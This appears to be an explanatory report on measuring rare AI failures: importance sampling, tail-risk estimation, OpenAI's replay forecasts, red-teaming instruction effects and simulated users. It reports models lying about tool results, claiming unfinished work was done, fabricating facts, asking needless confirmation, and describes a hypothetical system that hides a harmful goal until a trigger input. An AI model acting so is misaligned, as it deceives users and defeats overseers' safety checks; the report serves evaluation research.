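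The forecast can fail even without any shift. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, and that this jailbreak always works. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reflect the jailbreak. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 37%, but there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them contains the jailbreak and so succeeds every time.

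The closest later test is by Angell and colleagues. They sampled a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions described above and used the sample to predict the chance that the other 70% would include a query above a given level of risk. The predictions were close, but this was a much easier test than forecasting a month of real use, because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first and the random split could put rewordings of the same question in both. OpenAI's replay study did check its forecasts against real use, but it counted failures directly instead of extrapolating to rarer ones.

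### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating how often a rare event happens. Jones and colleagues suggested it as one way to measure small probabilities with little compute. Testers sample from a version of the model that fails often, then correct for the difference between that version and the safe model.

Suppose a model gives one particular harmful reply to a query once in 10,000 tries. Testers create a less safe version that gives the same reply 20% of the time, sample it 500 times, and get about 100 harmful replies. The original model is 2,000 times less likely to give that reply, so each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The original model's estimated failure rate is therefore 100 × 1/2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, they would probably have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have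 given an upper bound of 6 in 1,000.

The gain comes from the model's token probabilities, which ordinary tests do not use. Testers who can see them can calculate exactly how likely the model was to write a given reply, even if they have never seen it do so.

Angell and colleagues made the less safe version by activation steering, which changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They averaged the activations over a set of safe examples and a set of unsafe ones, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations as it wrote. They chose how strongly to steer, and how soon to return to the original model, so that the estimates varied as little as possible. On harmful questions and on questions designed to invite flattery or made-up facts, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

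Their brute-force comparison also shows that testing one answer per question can miss harmful answers. They put 313 harmful questions to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

Importance sampling can also go badly wrong without warning. Suppose the model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the less safe version fails in the first way 20% of the time but in the second only once in 100,000 tries. If we draw 500 samples from the less safe version, they will almost certainly contain no failures of the second type, and the estimate will be about half the true value. If one does appear, it counts as ten failures because the original model is ten times more likely to produce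 it, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true value.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the less safe version. They adjust the model's weights to make the event more common, and hold back the training when the correction factors become too uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared its results with independent estimates of the true probabilities. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, 128 samples after training put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16, averaged across events. Ordinary sampling would take about a billion tries to produce a one-in-a-billion event once.

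This is strong evidence that testers can measure probabilities far below what the rule of three can establish. But the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates took so much computation. The events were also easy for a program to recognise, such as the appearance of certain tokens in the text. For harmful advice, testers need a judge, and if the judge never recognises some type of harm, they will estimate its probability as zero however well they sample.

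Both methods need access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. Testers can instead split one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten leads to an unusually long answer, one in ten of those to a very long one, and so on, then six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Testers can estimate the probability of each step from a modest number of samples by starting from the prompts that got furthest in the step before. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this method to excessively long output and endless repetition.

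Both behaviours come in degrees, so the search can be guided by how strongly each run shows them, but many of the harms that worry developers are all-or-nothing. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data. The agent either deletes the data or does not, and a run in which it has not yet done so may give no sign of how close it is.

Sampling rare outputs can also show what they look like. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) examined stories with extreme readability scores, all written by a very small model. Many were highly repetitive text that no person would write, although the model assigned it a high probability. Testers who imagine only human-like mistakes could easily leave such text out of a test suite.

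Importance sampling over outputs estimates only one term of the formula for expected harm, P(y | x), for one input at a time. To get a failure rate for a month of use, the company has to repeat the estimate for many inputs and weight each result by how often people will send that input. In longer conversations, the next input also depends on how the user reacts to the last reply. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user, but any errors in the simulation would carry into the estimate.

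### Estimating risk from inside the network

All of these methods need to produce the failure, or at least get close to it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to avoid this requirement. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes working out the probability of a catastrophic output from the network's structure, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

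Suppose a detector counts an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all very large at once, and each is large for one input in 100. If the quantities vary independently, the probability that all 20 are large is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if they are always large on the same inputs, the probability is 1 in 100. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers understand the relationships between the quantities.

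The simplest version of the method follows these quantities through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a description of the inputs, such as their average and how they vary, and uses it to calculate a description of the first layer's activations. It replaces the result with a simpler approximation, then repeats the process for each layer until it reaches the output.

The Alignment Research Center itself considers this version fundamentally flawed, and uses a tiny network to illustrate one of the problems. The network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input. The second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but the approximation no longer includes how the first answer depends on the input, so it treats the two as separate coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

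The centre said that none of its methods had yet beaten importance sampling and that exact estimates are computationally infeasible in general. Its more modest aim is to notice when a system would sometimes cause a catastrophe on purpose, which should be much more likely than causing one by accident.

Researchers have made some progress since. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to a benchmark by Wu and Hilton, two of the researchers on the project. The task is to estimate how often a given token is a small language model's top prediction on random inputs. The true frequencies range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and Wu and Hilton measured them by running more than 4 billion inputs.

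In this setting, importance sampling means searching for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, it often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu split the rare event into steps, as described above, but applied the steps to the network's activations instead of its inputs. Their method beat importance sampling on all three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. An older method by Wu and Hilton recombines parts of the activations from different inputs. It did better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger, because its estimates tended to be too high.

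Part of the change may come from the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers before comparing them, which improved the scores of estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those answers in practice. Their networks also had only one, two or four layers, and the probability of a single next token is very different from the probability that an agent deletes a database.

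The centre has turned to simpler networks. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, its researchers now conjecture that whatever people can estimate by random sampling, they can estimate at least as well from the network's structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this conjecture in one case, that of untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are a basic type of neural network. The method tracks cumulants, which are numbers such as the mean and variance that summarise a distribution, from layer to layer.

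The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers, its best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was even greater for rare events. The researchers compare the result to the first step of a proof by induction, and expect the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder. This difficulty matters because a chat model's dangerous abilities come from its training.

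Even a perfect estimate of this kind would apply only to the distribution of inputs that someone chose. The centre gives the example of a system that secretly waits for one input before it does harm, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. If the testers cannot produce that solution, their distribution may give it almost no weight, and the correct estimate of the probability of harm under that distribution will be close to zero.

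## Whether the tested inputs resemble real use

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate in real use only if testers draw their inputs at random from real use. Most safety tests before release use questions that testers wrote themselves or chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's replay method, which Williams and colleagues tested, starts from real conversations instead.

### What a difficult test measures

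Suppose testers write 500 questions that they expect to cause trouble, and the chat model gives dangerous replies to 50 of them, or 10%. To turn this into a rate for real use, the company needs to know how often people send questions like these. If such questions make up 1 in 10,000 interactions, they will lead to one dangerous reply per 100,000 interactions, but if they make up 1 in 100, they will lead to one per 1,000. Dangerous replies to easier questions would add to this rate, and the test doesn't include any easier questions.

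OpenAI runs a test of this type on each new model, using real conversations in which earlier models replied badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the difficult prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. Williams and colleagues later found that, in real use, it produced disallowed violence in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies and disallowed sexual content in 110.2. Ranking the two problems by the test results would have put violence first, although disallowed sexual content was eight times as common in real use.

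A difficult test can also miss a change. Every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the prompts about extremism, while the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

These tests are still useful because a single failure proves that the model can fail in that way, and testers who search for severe failures can find some that are too rare to turn up in a random sample.

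### How instructions steer testers

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find harmful behaviour, and what they find depends partly on what they are told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. One set of instructions asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories.

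Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which only the instructions varied. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three types of harm, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked about making the poison ricin. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting sets. They tried every attack on each of five open models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, and had another model judge the replies.

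On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time. The rate fell to 5.1% when the instructions named loss of life and 5.3% when they named ricin. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best across all five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of attacks and 14.4% when they did not. Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that did not.

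Two honest reports on the same model, with the same attacker, could give success rates that differ by more than a factor of two. In the statistical analysis by Feffer and colleagues, a typical change in the type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change in the target model changed them by a factor of 1.31. They conclude that the coverage of a red-teaming exercise is largely a design decision. Testers may find little harm of some type because of the instructions they were given.

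The evidence is weaker for the effects of examples and definitions. These came with the five original sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets might explain the effects. The success rates also count mild and severe harms equally, and a broad instruction may succeed more often because it leads to milder requests. All the attackers were language models, and human testers might respond to instructions differently.

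### The replay method

The replay method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to the live product as possible.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
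4. **Estimate.** Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each kind, and count. The rate among the replayed replies is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Safety testers rarely check predictions against what happens in real use. Later data could show that a forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 replies was wrong, but they couldn't contradict a score on a set of difficult prompts, because the score doesn't predict what will happen in real use.

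Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 were kinds of disallowed content and the other nine mostly involved deceiving the user. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It therefore represented a large part of ChatGPT use, but people may well use temporary chats for different problems.

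The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. No one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts.

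OpenAI's paper and the blog post announcing it differ in places. The figures below come from the July 2026 version of the paper, which is more complete. The post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but doesn't mention the later revision or the main hypothesis test, which the method failed.

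### Where the forecasts succeeded

The replay usually predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts 7 (54%). In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues give these percentages for GPT-5.4 alone, but in the paper they cover all three releases. Four of the changes were for GPT-5.4, and the replay predicted all four correctly, while the difficult prompts predicted two.

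Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had the same perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. When small changes are included as well, the replay was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16. The replay did better in both comparisons, but its lead was smaller than in the headline percentages.

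The forecast rates were also close to the real ones in most categories. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 2 when the true rate is 4 is as large an error as forecasting 200 when it is 400. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

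| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly.

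The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and about 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The comparison also does little to test the grading, because the same model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled the replies both before and after release. If it fails to detect some form of harassment, that form will be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the two can still agree.

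The researchers also predicted that the audit would find no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 at a rate above about 0.003% (around 20 cases in the sample of 700,000). It found none. This result depends on the assumption that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence that it detects new kinds at all comes from a retrospective test, in which Williams and colleagues applied it to a replay for GPT-5.1 and it detected a new and quite common misbehaviour, using the browser as a calculator.

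### Where they failed

The first registered hypothesis was that the replay would forecast better than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The results did not support it. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replay about two times in three (p = 0.66).

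Williams and colleagues explain that their simulation has a constant bias and that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favors a forecast of no change. The replay was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

This defence is partly right, because a company most needs a warning about large changes. But before release, the company would have only the 20 forecasts and wouldn't know which rates were going to change, so it couldn't tell which forecasts to trust over last time's rates. Selecting the large changes afterwards also biases the comparison against the rival method of reusing last time's rates, because it leaves only cases where that method is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

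The second hypothesis was that the replay would beat estimates based on the difficult prompts. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The replay was more accurate in six of the nine categories where they could fit a line. Its advantage was not statistically significant with the forecasts registered before release (p = 0.13), but it was with the revised ones (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their data that had both favoured the replay, and correcting them left a borderline result (p = 0.047). They caution against treating it as confirmation of the hypothesis.

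The worst forecast, for the calculator habit, was too low by a factor of 21. Four other forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two: fabricated facts, extremism, claims of real-world experience, and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. All five were too low. Underestimates are the most harmful errors in a safety test because they make a model look safer than it is.

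### Separating the two sources of error

A replay can go wrong because users now send different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the live product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying it on its own conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate)

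The first two rates come from replays in the same simulated environment, so the first ratio measures only the effect of using older conversations. The second ratio compares two rates for the same model and the same conversations, so it measures the effect of the simulated environment. If the simulation were perfect, this ratio would be 1, apart from random variation. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel out.

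The environment caused most of the largest errors. According to Williams and colleagues, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had been perfect. The forecast for the calculator habit was wrong by a factor of about 20, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected.

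This result surprised the researchers. It is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software but cannot control what users will ask. However, the study measured how conversations shifted from one model to a similar one released about three months later, a period in which users had little reason to change their behavior.

The typical week-to-week variation in rates under a single model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of that variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

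### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept using the method, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described it as still experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". The card also gave an example of a measurement problem unrelated to users. Software removes personal details from the conversations before a replay, and OpenAI suspected that this made its graders see fabricated facts where there were none.

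OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a better way to use the forecasts, which is to compare replays of the old and new models rather than a replay of the new model with the old model's real rates. Any bias that affects both replays equally then cancels out. OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5. It also replayed GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and found a median error of a factor of 1.2, which suggests that the environment had become more realistic.

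But OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 itself against the real rates, because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore still the only release for which OpenAI had made forecasts without knowing the outcomes and then published how accurate they were.

### Old public conversations

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside testers cannot replay them. Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have what they wrote published. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

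The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. This result is modest, but the conversations used for these forecasts were two or three years old and came from people who knew their words would be public.

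Outside testers also cannot see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to identify deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two older models in a companion post to the paper, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, and got somewhat worse results. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates.

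They also looked separately at six misbehaviours most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. They report that the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, because the six are among the eight categories of misalignment, where the average error was only a factor of 3.6. The two figures cannot be averages on the same scale. The forecasts for agent-like behaviour were clearly much worse, but how much worse is uncertain.

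This is probably because WildChat contains little agent use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only said hello. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where people use agents much less than in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Nobody has yet shown that we can predict how a coding agent will misbehave from public conversations.

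WildChat also provides some support for adversarial tests. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and ranked them by how often a judge found anything wrong. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. A test that doesn't measure how often failures occur in real use may therefore still show which of two models is safer. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common mistakes, in which case the agreement is little evidence about the serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find.

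### From one model to the next

The replay forecast most rates well when it used recent conversations with a model's immediate predecessor. It did less well with old public conversations, and worst for behaviour that those conversations hardly included. Its accuracy therefore depended on recent field data, which it used to estimate P(x), the first term of the formula for expected harm, on the assumption that next month's users would ask roughly what last month's users had asked.

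Williams and colleagues do not claim that the method would still work after a large, sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose the company gives its chat model the ability to send emails. Few of last month's users will have asked it to send one, because they knew it could not. A replay would therefore predict very few emails to the wrong person, however often the new model makes that mistake when someone does ask. A larger sample of the same conversations would not help much, because users have not yet made most of these requests.

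The replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't capture how users react to what the model says. In early experiments, the researchers simulated several more turns, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. One reply may be enough to forecast misbehaviours that a grader can recognise in a single reply, which are the only ones the study counted. It is less likely to be enough for harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a user's growing dependence on the model.

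A company that has never released a chat model has no conversations of its own to replay. It could start from WildChat, a collection of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, but the published error rates for WildChat also all come from OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the forecasts would be as good for other companies' models.

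## Simulated people in place of real ones

Whether a reply from the chat model hurts anyone often depends on what the person does next. Suppose someone asks about a sudden, severe headache. The model may answer well if they mention a stiff neck and badly if they don't, and advice to go to hospital doesn't help someone who ignores it. A replay that stops after one reply doesn't show how the person responds. To continue the conversation, testers usually have another language model write the user's side.

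If xₜ is the user's message at turn t, and yₜ is the system's reply, the probability of a whole conversation is

∏ P(xₜ | all earlier turns) × P(yₜ | xₜ and all earlier turns)

The developer can run the real system, but a simulated user replaces the real person at every turn, so the simulation's errors can multiply. For example, suppose people come to harm if and only if they leave out an important symptom and then don't ask again when they feel worse. If 50% of real people leave out the symptom and 40% of those don't ask again, 20% come to harm. If the figures for simulated users are 10% and 20%, the forecast is 2%, a tenth of the true rate.

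The language model playing the user is an untested model of people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulated users write long, polite messages that explain all their reasoning, and attributes this to training language models to be helpful assistants. The only way to find out how much such differences from real users matter is to give real people the same tasks.

### Patients, real and simulated

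*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical advice in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a response, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

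Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. They later repeated the study with GPT-4o in place of the participants and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in total.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
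| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the best response about as often as the people with models, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations suggest that both users and models contributed to the poor results. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they read the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Users also struggled to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often (38.7%). The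 models' advice was sometimes inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The simulated patients reproduced part of this loss. They named relevant conditions much less often than the models did alone, but still almost twice as often as real people. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios were dangerous. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did, while real people's choices varied. Where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing a response, real people did only two or three points better. How often simulated patients named relevant conditions was unrelated to how often real people did.

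The study tested one simulator with one prompt on ten scenarios, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would too. The participants were also standing in for real patients. None was in pain or afraid, and real patients may describe their symptoms better or worse than people who have only read about them.

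### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also compares real and simulated users. It uses τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays a customer with a task, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent looks up and changes records to complete the task, and a program then checks whether the records are correct. In the study, 451 people in the United States and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

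The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People kept 29.0% of their messages to three words or fewer, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0% of its messages. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of being useless, while many simulators politely suggested another approach.

Simulators also tended to give information too early. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, made a mistake when logging in, and could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, finished the same task in three turns because it wrote full sentences that contained everything the agent needed.

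The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who used the most favourable simulator would have expected a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%. The agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, but it did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success with these four mainly to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

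Simulated users often grade the service as well, and Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's grades with people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The program that checks the records could not replace human ratings either. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the human customers considered 70.6% successful.

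### What the similarity index averages

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator's resemblance to people in an index from 0 to 100, which is the plain average of six scores. Four of these compare behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information they contain and when, how the user seeks or gives clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. Each consists of several measurements, such as the share of polite messages. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

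100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent.

The researchers collected three sets of human conversations and compared them with each other. This gave an index of 92.7, a realistic ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table compares it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked 28th out of 31.

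| Score | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Of the simulators tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the closest estimate of how often the agent fails with real people, although it wrote and reacted very differently from them. The estimate may have been accurate by luck, because some of the simulator's unrealistic behavior made the agent's job easier and some made it harder. Those errors might not cancel out with a different agent.

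The formula also treats some small differences as large ones. In a set of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and one simulator never did, so it scored 0 on that measurement. GPT-4o scored 48 on politeness even though it was polite three times as often as people. Because the behaviour scores compare averages, a simulator that always plays a moderately impatient customer could match a population in which most people are patient and a few are furious. If the agent fails only with the furious ones, this simulator would miss the failures.

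Using a more capable model does not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated. It became less polite, as intended, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

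### Which simulator, and which people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench's retail tasks to study how much results depend on who plays the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing the simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore report an improvement of nearly nine percentage points without changing the agent.

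For the comparison with people, they recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They ran the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from none to five, so the agent's average success rate on these tasks with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%. These averages are fairly close, but the simulation was too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Averaged over all the difficulty levels, the gap between success rates with simulated customers and with people was 15.1 percentage points.

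Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row has often been unlucky and would do better in another five attempts. But bad luck cannot explain differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same five runs.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulation, in points |
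|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The errors were largest for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent also succeeded less often on their tasks, a difference that remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded on 52.1% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although the AAVE group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation matched Indian participants as poorly as AAVE speakers. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

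The simulation was also misleading about why tasks failed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Most failures with people came from the customer's side, such as misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulation might spend months correcting the agent's mistakes when designing it to cope with confused customers would help more.

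### Ranking systems and catching gross errors

Simulated users can be useful even if the success rates measured with them are wrong. A company choosing between two versions of its chat model only needs to know which is better, and a simulator that inflates both versions' success rates equally will still rank them correctly.

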